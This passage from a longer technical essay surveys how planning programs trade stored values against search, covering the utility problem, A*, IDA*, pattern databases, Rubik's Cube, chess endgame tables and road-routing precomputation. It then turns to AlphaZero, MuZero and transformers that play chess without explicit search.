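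Chess suggests that the shared part can be large. Hubinger and colleagues cite chess, Go and shogi as games where rules fixed in training are not enough, and note that the best programs add a tree search guided by learned heuristics. These heuristics are useful even in positions that never came up in training. If each position counted as its own environment, $N$ would be enormous and training could contribute almost nothing to any one of them. They concede in a footnote that $N$ is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

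The preparation that search needs may also depend on the environments. The model treats $f(x)$ as roughly independent of $N$, on the assumption that search is a general method that works much the same way everywhere. Another commenter replied that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was given the rules of each game, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn how its surroundings work. If the robot needs $h(x)$ bits of preparation for each building before it can do $x$ bits of search there, search adds at most $x - h(x)$ bits per building, however many buildings there are.

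The same discussion produced a case where the assumption does seem to hold. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a hash function called SHA-256 scrambles the string. After ten turns, one player wins if the first binary digit of the result is 1. Similar strings give unrelated results, so experience with one position doesn't help with the next, while a search of at most 1,024 sequences solves any game from its start. The game was meant to refute a commenter's claim that learned heuristics can reach any level of performance. The commenter then restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks and admitted to not knowing how to define them. Office buildings are very different from the hash game because they have corridors, doors and lifts in common.

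### What the store costs to use

The break-even rule above ignores the time it takes to look up a number. In the 1980s, researchers found that lookup time was often too long to ignore in programs that learned rules or fragments of plans from problems they had solved. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, warned that programs that save plans risk being overwhelmed by how many they have. His program MORRIS kept a fragment of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. He later named this difficulty the utility problem. Holder (1990), in *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning*, explains that it arises because, as rules accumulate, checking which ones apply can take more time than applying them saves.

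The remedy in PRODIGY, a later program that learned rules for guiding its own search, was to keep accounts for each rule. PRODIGY estimated what the rule cost to check, how much search it saved when it applied, and how often it applied. A rule that costs $c$ to check and saves $g$ in a fraction $p$ of cases is worth keeping only if

$$p\,g > c.$$

PRODIGY stopped considering a rule once its estimated utility became negative. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state the same criterion for control knowledge in general in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*. Holder reports that tracking the rules' utility and simplifying their conditions improved performance substantially.

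The twelve-step robot can run into the same trouble. Its table saves it from examining 57,000 nodes on each task whose goal it has stored. Suppose it keeps the numbers for all its goals in one unsorted list, reads the whole list for each of the sixty candidates it meets, and can compare a hundred entries in the time it takes to examine one node. With $G$ stored goals, the list has $60G$ entries, and the reading for each task takes as long as examining $36G$ nodes. If every task has a stored goal, the robot plans faster without the table once it stores more than about 1,600 goals. If only one task in ten does, the limit is about 160.

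A sorted or indexed list would remove most of that work, because the robot could go straight to the right entry. Indexing is harder when a rule has general conditions, such as "the robot is carrying a key that fits some door on its route", which the program has to test against the situation in many possible ways. Soar, another learning program of the period, had the same problem. Holder reports that Tambe and Rosenbloom responded by restricting Soar's rules to simpler conditions, so that the work of checking a rule grew only in proportion to the number of its conditions. Soar then needed more rules to cover the same situations, and it was unclear whether it might need exponentially more. In experiments with a third program, EGGS, limited use of the learned rules gave better speed and accuracy than full use.

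Stored methods can also enlarge the search. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, point out that a planner treats each macro-action as one more option at every step. If the twelve-step robot gets ten macro-actions of three steps each, it has twenty options at each step instead of ten. If four of them make up the whole route, the search shrinks to $20^4$, or 160,000 nodes. If two fit, the route is eight choices long and the search is still about 39 times smaller than the original. If only one fits, the search is ten times larger than without macro-actions, and if none fit, it is about 4,000 times larger. Finkelstein and Markovitch therefore keep a macro-action only if it takes the solver from a local minimum, a state where no single step looks like an improvement, to a better state.

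Storing the worth of subgoals changes only the order in which the planner considers its existing options, so it adds only the lookup to the planner's running time. In a table indexed directly by state, a lookup takes one memory access however many entries there are, and the limit becomes the size of the table. Goal-specific distance tables for puzzles and road maps avoid the computation that matching requires in this way.

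## Precomputed distances in puzzles and road maps

Programs that store distances mostly use them inside a search called A\* ("A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. For every state $n$ it reaches, A\* adds the cost of the path so far, $g(n)$, to a heuristic estimate of the cost still to come, $h(n)$:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

It then works in a loop:

1. Put the start on a list of open states.
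2. Take the state with the lowest $f$ off the list. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise work out every state that is one action away, compute its $f$ and add it to the list, unless the search has already found an equally cheap path to it.
4. Go back to step 2.

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A\* always finds a cheapest path, because as long as a cheaper path to the goal exists, some state on it is still on the list with a lower $f$, and A\* takes that state first. If $h$ is zero everywhere, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads out from the start in all directions. If $h$ is exact, A\* goes almost straight to the goal.

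A\* has to store every state it has generated, so on a large puzzle it fills the computer's memory long before it finishes. Korf's iterative-deepening A\*, or IDA\*, stores little more than its current path. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\*, using Conditional Distributions* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. IDA\* starts with a threshold equal to $h$ of the starting state. It follows one path as deep as it can and turns back whenever $f$ exceeds the threshold. If it runs out of paths without finding the goal, it raises the threshold to the lowest $f$ that made it turn back and starts again. Repeating the shallow part of the search adds little work, because most of the nodes in a growing tree are in its deepest layer.

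### Building a pattern database

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four frame with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. About $10^{13}$ arrangements are reachable from the solved one. The usual quick estimate of the moves remaining is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. It is admissible because each move shifts one tile by one square, but it is often much too low because it ignores tiles getting in each other's way.

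Culberson and Schaeffer (1998), in *Pattern Databases*, replaced this estimate with a table of exact distances in a simpler puzzle. One of their tables covers the seven tiles that belong in the right-hand column and the bottom row. To build it, they erased the numbers on the other eight tiles, so that arrangements differing only in those tiles became the same pattern. That leaves 518,918,400 patterns, each standing for 20,160 arrangements of the full puzzle. A program worked backward from the solved pattern to all patterns one move away, then two, and so on, and recorded the number of moves for each. Each table took less than an hour to compute on a machine with 128 processors. The positions of the seven tiles and the empty square give an entry's address, so a program can read it in one memory access. Any solution of the full puzzle also puts these seven tiles in place, so the stored number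 can't exceed the true distance.

A second table covered seven tiles around the bottom left-hand corner. Culberson and Schaeffer then solved a standard set of 100 puzzles with IDA\*:

| Estimate | Nodes searched | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance alone | 36.3 billion | – |
| With the column-and-row table | 105 million | 346-fold |
| With the corner table | 83 million | 437-fold |
| With half of each table | 35 million | 1,038-fold |

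The number of nodes searched fell 1,179-fold on the twenty hardest puzzles and 240-fold on the twenty easiest. But the program that searched 1,038 times fewer nodes ran only about six times faster, because it looked up as many as 26 reflected and rotated versions of each arrangement, while the Manhattan distance takes almost no time to compute. A version with only two lookups searched more nodes but ran twelve times faster. This is a milder form of the utility problem that the 1980s rule learners had.

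Culberson and Schaeffer call each pattern a subgoal, but their table stores the number of moves needed to reach the subgoal, not the worth of having reached it. The program also still searches for a solution. If an entry is too low, the program examines more nodes but still finds a shortest solution. The delivery robot's stored worth for the key, by contrast, is too high once the laboratory door is unlocked, and A\* can return a plan with a needless detour if its estimates are too high.

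### An hour of preparation for Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ reachable states and, after removing redundant turns, a branching factor of about 13.35. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, stored the number of moves needed to solve the eight corner pieces from each of their 88,179,840 configurations. Two more tables covered the twelve edge pieces in groups of six, with 42,577,920 entries each. At half a byte per entry, the three tables used 82 megabytes, and computing them took about an hour. The heuristic is the largest of the three stored distances and averages 8.878 moves, against 5.5 for a Manhattan distance on the edge pieces.

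Korf scrambled ten cubes with 100 random turns each and solved all of them optimally, which nobody had done before, as far as he could tell. One needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The searches ran at about 700,000 nodes a second and took 3.7 billion nodes for the easiest cube and just over a trillion for the hardest. Korf estimated that a complete search to 18 moves would take less than four weeks with the tables and more than 250 years with the Manhattan distance.

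In the earlier example of a robot with sixty candidate places, a table saved more computation than it took to build from the second task with the same goal. Korf's tables do so on the first cube, because he built them in a simplified puzzle that is far smaller than the search they shorten. But they serve only one goal, so a player who wanted to finish with a checkerboard pattern instead of six plain faces would need new ones.

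Korf also worked out how much memory a given speed requires. Let $n$ be the number of states, $m$ the number of stored values and $b$ the branching factor. A random cube is then about $\log_b n$ moves from the goal, and the average stored distance is about $\log_b m$. If the table saves that many levels of search, the number of nodes is

$$t \approx b^{\,\log_b n - \log_b m} = \frac{n}{m}.$$

For the cube, the formula gives about 250 billion nodes, while the experiments averaged 353 billion. Both approximations in the derivation are too low, and Korf suggests that their errors partly cancel. If the formula holds, doubling the memory halves the search. But solving problems that are one move longer in the same time takes a table about 13 times as large, so the memory needed grows exponentially instead of the time. The memory must also be fast. Korf calculated that a disk with a ten-millisecond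 delay would allow only 100 lookups a second, 7,000 times too slow.

Korf compared his program with a method by Fiat and colleagues that uses no heuristic. It generates states from both the scrambled cube and the solved one in a fixed sorted order, so it can find a state common to both without storing either set in full. On 18-move searches, his version of this method took about twice as long as the program with tables, and he thought he could narrow the gap. For this puzzle, storing distances was convenient and fast, but a planner without them was almost as good. However, the method needs reversible moves and a way to generate states in sorted order, and many planning problems have neither.

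### Less depth, same branching factor

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A\**, analysed in general what a heuristic saves. Breyer and Korf (2008), in *Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search*, restate their formula. The number of nodes that IDA\* expands in a search to depth $d$ is approximately

$$E(d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} N_i\, P(d-i),$$

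where $N_i$ is the number of nodes at depth $i$ of the tree without any heuristic, and $P(x)$ is the fraction of states with an estimate of at most $x$. A node at depth $i$ survives only if $i + h \le d$, so its estimate must be at most $d-i$. If every node has $b$ successors, $N_i = b^i$ and the sum becomes

$$E(d) = b^d \sum_{j=0}^{d} \frac{P(j)}{b^{\,j}}.$$

The terms of the second factor shrink so fast that it soon settles at a constant. Each further move therefore multiplies the size of the search by $b$, with or without the heuristic. If every state had the same estimate $e$, the constant would be about $b^{-e}$ and the size of the search would be about $b^{d-e}$, as if the goal were $e$ moves nearer. Before this analysis, many researchers thought a heuristic lowered the branching factor.

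On Rubik's Cube, Korf's searches grew about 13-fold from depth 16 to depth 17, almost the full branching factor. Measured by the nodes it saved, his heuristic took about 7.3 moves off the depth, less than its average estimate of about 9. Taking 9 moves off a 17-move search should have left about 1.4 billion nodes, but the search expanded 122 billion. The reduction was smaller because a search prunes states with high estimates and continues from states with low ones, so the states it meets have lower estimates than a random sample.

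The formula also has limits as a forecast. It describes deep searches, and Zahavi and colleagues show that it can be far off for a single starting state at the depths people actually search. It also describes one puzzle and one heuristic, whose estimates do not grow with $d$. If a planner's estimates always covered 70 per cent of the remaining distance, a branching factor of 13.35 would shrink to an effective 2.2, and the search would still grow exponentially, but much more slowly. Such estimates are hard to maintain on ever longer tasks, since a table of fixed size covers a shrinking share of the distance.

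Breyer and Korf describe how dividing memory among several tables can reduce a search more than using one large table. In their model, a single table of size $s$ reduces the nodes of a search without a heuristic to a fraction $(1+\log_b s)/s$, whatever the depth. If two tables cover separate parts of the problem and each counts only the moves in its own part, the program can add their values, and the remaining fraction is the product of the two tables' fractions. With ten options at each step, two tables of a million entries would then cut the search as much as one table of about 250 billion. On the 15-puzzle, one table for seven tiles and one for the other eight left an average of 76,037 nodes in a search to depth 50, compared with about 5.1 million using the Manhattan distance. The multiplication rule is exact only if the parts are independent. Breyer and Korf confirmed it on the Towers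 of Hanoi puzzle, where the discs are independent. Tiles compete for squares, so their distances are not quite independent. The parts of the delivery problem are also dependent, because the parcel's route depends on whether the robot has the key.

### When a nearly perfect estimate is not enough

Pohl proved in 1977 that A\* needs only a linear number of nodes if its heuristic is never wrong by more than a constant number of steps. His proof assumes a single goal state and only one route to each state. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, point out that the standard test problems in planning break the second assumption, and show that A\* can then need far more nodes, even when the heuristic is off by only one or two steps.

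One of their examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. They gave A\* a hypothetical heuristic equal to the true remaining distance minus a constant. With an even number of balls, A\* still has to examine about half of all reachable states when the constant is one, and nearly all of them when it is three. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so almost every state lies on a shortest plan or one only slightly longer, and a slightly low estimate can't rule these states out. For four balls, the shortest plan has 11 steps and an error of one leaves at least 125 states to examine. For sixteen balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps and the same error leaves at least 5,046,269.

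They found the same in the blocks world. Moving the top block of a fifteen-block tower to the bottom requires searching at least 103 million states when the estimated distance to the goal is off by one.

Gripper is hard because the planner must find the shortest plan. Planners that accept any workable plan solve the whole standard set in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8 of its 20 tasks. Helmert and Röger observe that most of the work goes into proving that no shorter plan exists. They also note that tasks of any size become easy if the planner treats the balls as interchangeable. This changes how the problem is described, and a better estimate could not have had the same effect.

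When some actions cost much more than others, A\* can search far more states than it needs to, even if a short plan is enough. *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (Cushing, Benton and colleagues, 2017) describes a counter that a planner can only raise or lower by one. The counter wraps around, so the planner can reach the goal by going two steps down from zero or by counting up almost to the maximum. One of the two downward steps has a very high cost, and every upward step has a low cost. Going down has the lowest total cost, but if the counter has 30 binary digits, a search that ranks states by cost first tries hundreds of millions of upward steps. Ranking states by the number of steps finds the plan at once. The paper therefore recommends guiding the search with estimates of a plan's length, even when the planner's aim is to minimize cost. An agent's stored estimates of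 cost can thus be accurate and still guide its search poorly.

### Storing everything

According to Korf, large tables of heuristic values originated in programs for two-player games such as draughts. These endgame tables, or tablebases, give the exact result under best play for positions with only a few pieces left. The program that builds a chess table starts from every checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. A program with the table plays perfectly without looking more than one move ahead.

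The memory needed grows quickly with the number of pieces. Two kings and a queen can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 ways, and either player may be to move, so the table has at most 499,968 entries. For one particular set of seven pieces, the same calculation gives about 6.3 trillion. A game starts with 32 pieces, but complete tables exist only for endings with up to seven, kings included, and these take up more than ten terabytes even when compressed. An eighth piece would make each table up to 57 times as large and add many new combinations of pieces.

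Even an exact table can be wrong if its description of the state leaves out something that matters. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Older tables don't account for this rule, so some of the positions they list as won are drawn in a real game.

### Road maps, where every trip has a new goal

A route planner gets a different start and destination with almost every request, so a table for one destination is of little use. Storing the distance between every pair of junctions would cover all trips, but a map with 20 million junctions has 400 trillion ordered pairs, which would take up 1.6 million gigabytes at four bytes each. Three methods avoid this by using the fact that, in road networks, nearly all long trips from one area leave it through the same few places.

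The first method, transit nodes, stores the distances between a few thousand such places, typically on motorways. For each junction, it also stores the distances to the handful of transit nodes through which long trips leave the neighbourhood. If there are 10,000 transit nodes and each junction uses ten of them, the planner stores about 300 million distances. For a long trip, it compares the 100 ways of pairing one of the ten nodes near the start with one of the ten near the destination. For short trips, it uses an ordinary search.

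Contraction hierarchies rank junctions by importance and remove them one at a time, least important first. If the quickest way between two neighbours of a removed junction ran through it, the program adds a shortcut between them with the combined travel time. A query searches forward from the start and backward from the destination, always moving to more important junctions, until the two searches meet. In a hub labelling, each junction has a list of hubs and its distance to each. The program chooses the lists so that any two junctions share a hub on a quickest route between them. A query adds the two distances for each shared hub and takes the lowest total.

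On a road network the size of a continent, Dijkstra's algorithm takes a second or more for a long trip. Contraction hierarchies take a fraction of a millisecond, and transit nodes and hub labels take a few microseconds or less. Preparing the data takes minutes to hours, but the same data serves every trip on the map. This is evidence against the simplest reading of step 2 of the argument, in which each new task adds its full amount of computation, because millions of goals share one store. Like the twelve-step robot's reusable costs between candidates, the stored distances include no estimate of how good a place is. A motorway junction is useful only for particular starts and destinations. However, the methods depend on bottlenecks in the road network, and Gripper has no comparable set of states that all good plans must pass through.

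Traffic makes stored distances out of date. Customizable route planning, developed at Microsoft Research, deals with this by separating the road layout, which changes slowly, from travel times, which change often. It first uses the layout to divide the map into nested cells with few roads crossing their borders. It then uses current conditions to compute the travel times between each cell's border points. A cell with 20 border points needs at most 400 such times. When one road slows down, the program recomputes only the cells that contain it, starting with the smallest. A query uses the full map near the start and destination and the stored times everywhere between, which is slower than a hub labelling query but still takes only milliseconds.

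Refreshing the whole map takes seconds, so the planner can do it often. Refreshing is possible because each stored time belongs to a known cell, and the program keeps a record of the roads used to compute it. The delivery robot keeps no such record for the key.

### Estimates that a program learns or writes

A table needs an entry for each pattern, which becomes a problem as puzzles grow. Culberson and Schaeffer noted that enough memory to cover the contents of eight of the 15-puzzle's sixteen squares would cover only six of the twenty-five in the 24-puzzle. A neural network can replace the table by computing an estimate for any state. Agostinelli and co-authors at the University of California, Irvine, did this for Rubik's Cube with DeepCubeA, published in 2019. They scrambled solved cubes and trained a network to estimate the number of moves remaining, adjusting each estimate toward one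 plus the lowest estimate among the neighbouring states. A variant of A\* then used the network as its heuristic. It solved every test cube, but not always by the shortest route, because a learned estimate can be too high and so is not guaranteed to be admissible.

Like Korf's tables, that network served one goal. Later work has tried to cover many goals with one heuristic. In 2025, Corrêa and co-authors gave large language models a description of a planning domain and asked them to write heuristics as Python functions. They tested the candidates on small training tasks and kept the best one for each domain. Searches guided by these heuristics solved more new tasks than searches using the standard general-purpose ones. Such a function takes the goal as an input and computes an estimate each time, so the program stores a method for judging states rather than a fixed worth for each subgoal.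 The language model has to write the function only once per domain.

Those domains, like the cube and the chessboard, come with a complete list of actions and their effects. A route planner gets its road closures as data. An agent that is still learning what its actions do can't usefully search backward, because it doesn't know which states come before the goal. The success of stored distances in these domains is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose model is incomplete or wrong. These programs also can't test step 5 of the argument, because the goal arrives from outside with each problem and the search measures every state against it. For example, a route planner that holds millions of distances to motorway junctions still sends a driver along a country lane when the lane is quicker.

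## Chess and Go programs with and without search

Chess programs can look up an exact result only when seven or fewer pieces are left, so for most of a game they have to search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about $10^{118}$ possible games in which each player makes 40 moves. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, examined about 70 million positions a second in 2017, or 4.2 billion in a minute. That is enough to try every sequence of six moves, three by each player. Alpha-beta pruning skips a branch as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an option already examined, and at best it doubles the depth. Even then, the search stops before the game ends, so the program needs an evaluation function to estimate who is winning.

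For many years Stockfish evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features that its programmers had chosen. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list some of these features, including points for each piece, pawn structure and king safety. They note that programs treat such a sum as accurate only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending. Suppose White's queen, worth nine points, has just taken a pawn, worth one, that another pawn defends. White is a point ahead, but will be eight points behind after Black takes the queen. Stockfish avoids this error by searching through the pending captures before applying the sum.

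The error in this example is large, but searching one move further exposes it. Programs pair search with evaluation mainly because search corrects mistakes that show up within a few moves, while the evaluation covers the rest of the game, which search can't reach. The pairing works less well when a move's consequences appear much later. In Go, a "ladder" is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised to find that their program AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

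### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, has one neural network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time. For every move in the tree, it keeps the policy's probability $P$, the number of visits $N$ and the average value $Q$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each round of the search is a simulation with four stages:

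1. Selection: the program starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score, again and again, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree and lists the possible moves with zero visits each.
3. Evaluation: the network computes the position's value and a probability for each of its moves.
4. Backup: the program goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it and includes the new value in each average. A value that is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

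In the first stage, the score of a move is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The second term is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ is about 1.25 in the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe for their program MuZero.

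Suppose a position has three moves with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After 16 simulations, the first move has 12 visits and an average value of 0.5, the second has three visits and an average of 0.6, and the third has one visit and an average of 0.2. Their scores are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.45, so the next simulation tries the second move. If that simulation reaches a position with a value of 0.2, the second move's average falls to 0.5 and its score to 0.71. The first move now has the highest score, 0.78, so the search returns to it. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be a fluke.

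"Monte Carlo" refers to an older way of doing the third stage. From each new position, the program played quick, partly random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. These playouts need no stored value, but they are a poor substitute for one. Estimating an even chance of winning with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 playouts, or 20,000 moves if each playout lasts 200 moves. The estimate also reflects how the game would go between two weak players. The best Go programs before AlphaGo used playouts and reached strong amateur level. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 combined playouts with a value network, and AlphaGo Zero used the network without playouts.

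### How search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move. Every position from these games gave the network two targets. The first, $\pi$, is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The second, $z$, is $+1$ if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ if not. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

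$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value $v$ toward the actual result, the second pulls the policy's probabilities $p$ toward the search's choices, and the third, whose constant $c$ is different from the one in the search, keeps the weights small. If the policy gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the search visited them 400, 1,100 and 100 times, training moves the probabilities toward 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The next search then starts with better probabilities for choosing which moves to examine, so it can use its simulations to look further ahead.

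In this way, the network amortizes the search. The search still takes computation during training, where playing the games uses more than everything else combined. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games for MuZero and 16 to train its network on them. Training also has to prepare the network for any position that might arise, whereas the distance tables for puzzles serve one goal and took about an hour to build.

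### Removing the search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move. The network alone, playing whichever move had the highest probability, reached 3,055, 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which ran on 176 graphics processors. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of games. By the Elo formula, the network would beat the full system about once in 211,000 games, but this is an extrapolation, because the 2,130-point gap depends on games against players of intermediate strength.

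In this comparison, the player without search also lost the use of the value estimate, because it relied only on the policy. In the terms of the delivery robot, it kept its stored choices and dropped its stored worth. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the two outputs separately in chess. They used AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, and held a tournament that included these versions:

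| Program | Policy only | Value only | Both, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A player with only a value network has to look one move ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best. In both programs, a player using stored worth in this way was rated higher, by 215 and 126 Elo points, than one using only the policy's stored choices of move. Adding search and the policy to the value network raised the rating by a further 478 and 440 points, enough to win more than 90 per cent of games against the value network alone.

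AlphaZero and Stockfish combine search and evaluation in different ways. In their 100-game match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, nearly 900 times as many, but AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's network, which focused the search on the most promising lines. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so better stored evaluations made further search more useful.

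How much search helps depends on the game. In Go, MuZero, which plans with a learned model instead of the rules, trained with searches of about a tenth of a second and kept getting stronger with searches of up to ten seconds. On Atari games, improvement stopped at about 100 simulations a move, and the program already played well with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari, or that the policy may already have learned most of what search would add. Search still helped during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained without search improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

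Go and chess also make the value of a position easy to learn, because every game ends in a result, even between two players who move at random. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and take a long sequence of correct actions, MuZero scored zero, while a human player scored about 4,750. Neither search nor a value network helps much if the program never encounters a reward in training.

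### Paying for strength before or during the game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search could be replaced by more training. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 small networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and tested them with searches of one to 512 positions a move. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation allowed about 15 times less search at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

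Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He explains the similar rates by saying that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play over the whole range of positions.

Training saves computation overall when a program plays enough moves. Suppose training a network takes as much computation as choosing a million moves by search. Training ten times as much takes an extra nine million moves' worth of computation and saves 14/15 of the search on each move, so the savings match the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much extra computation and saves a fifteenth as much per move, so the savings match it only after 1.4 billion moves. The robot's table of subgoal distances had saved at least as much computation as it took to build by the second task, because that robot kept returning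 to the same goal.

Jones also varied the board size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that the training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each increase in width. This growth is exponential, but far slower than that of the tree of possible games. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 alone multiplies the number of orders in which players can fill the board by more than $10^{31}$. The result supports both step 1 of the argument and the main reply to it, since the computation needed to plan well still grows quickly but is far less than exhaustive search would need. A later study of Connect Four and Pentago, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), found similar regularities in how strength grows with training, so they are not peculiar to Hex.

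Stockfish uses a smaller learned evaluator than AlphaZero and searches far more positions. In 2020, it adopted a type of network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi programs. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first layer by adding and subtracting a few numbers instead of recomputing it. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network learned from evaluations by an earlier version of Stockfish. Stockfish already searched tens of millions of positions a second when its developers replaced its evaluation function. The change would have been pointless if enough search made stored value unnecessary.

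Search also determines how a program's time is divided among moves. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish 16 in two ways that took about equally long. One version spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which it could divide freely among the moves, and it was 224 Elo points stronger.

### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a network can play using stored value alone. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 24 years of computing on one processor. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The trained network evaluates each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

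The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached 2,299 in the tournament, 171 points below AlphaZero with search and 412 below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Against human players on Lichess, its rating was 2,895, which is grandmaster level there. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. Larger networks brought diminishing returns. Growing from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size again added 40.

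The network's weaknesses show what search contributes. A chess master who reviewed the games found occasional tactical mistakes that a few moves of search would expose. The network also played aimlessly in winning positions. When many moves are almost certain to win, their stored values are almost the same, so a network with no plan can switch between ways of winning and never finish the game. In one position it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had winning chances above 99 per cent. Stored distances to checkmate would not have this problem, because the distance falls with every correct move.

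The network also can't predict a draw by repetition, because its input leaves out earlier positions in the game. Older endgame tables that ignore the fifty-move rule have a similar flaw.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) reintroduced search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games written as text. It predicts the position after a move, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each, so it needs no separate program that knows the rules. To prevent aimless play, they also trained it to output the move a chess engine would choose, so in effect it stores a choice of move alongside the values.

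In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses the transformer to propose moves, predict the resulting positions and estimate their values. Schultz and colleagues report grandmaster-level chess when this search considers roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with up to millions for traditional engines.

In internal search, the transformer itself writes out a small search tree as text and then chooses a move. In one position, its immediate estimates favoured a move to d6, but a written search one move deep, with three options at each step, found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The transformer played better as it was allowed to write out more search. However, written trees quickly become long. Schultz and colleagues left out trees three moves deep with five options at each step because they were too long, although such a tree has only 155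 positions.

Better networks narrow the gap between programs with and without search, but they don't close it. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a network by the Leela Chess Zero team, beats their own network of comparable size while using less computation. Some evidence from inside chess networks suggests that they look ahead even without explicit search.

### Search without stored value

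Most of these experiments remove the search and keep the stored values. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, did the reverse in a simple game called Tightrope. It has eleven states in a chain and 100 actions in each, most of which end the game. In the harder version, the only reward is at the far end. If 95 of the 100 actions in each state end the game, a random playout from the start reaches the reward about once in ten trillion tries. Pure tree search with random playouts did badly.

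Two other programs in the comparison learned from their searches. One, modelled on AlphaZero, learned its policy from how often the search visited each action. With few simulations, the search visited mostly fatal actions, and training reinforced them. The other, SAVE, stored the estimated value of each action, so a fatal action got a low value however often the search tried it. Even with small searches, SAVE solved every setting with frequent rewards and most of those with a single reward. With larger searches, both programs learned the game.

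This is evidence for step 4 of the argument in cases where search is scarce. The evidence comes from a game that suits storage very well, because the same actions are safe every time and the goal always lies in the same direction.

### Estimating the work left in a proof

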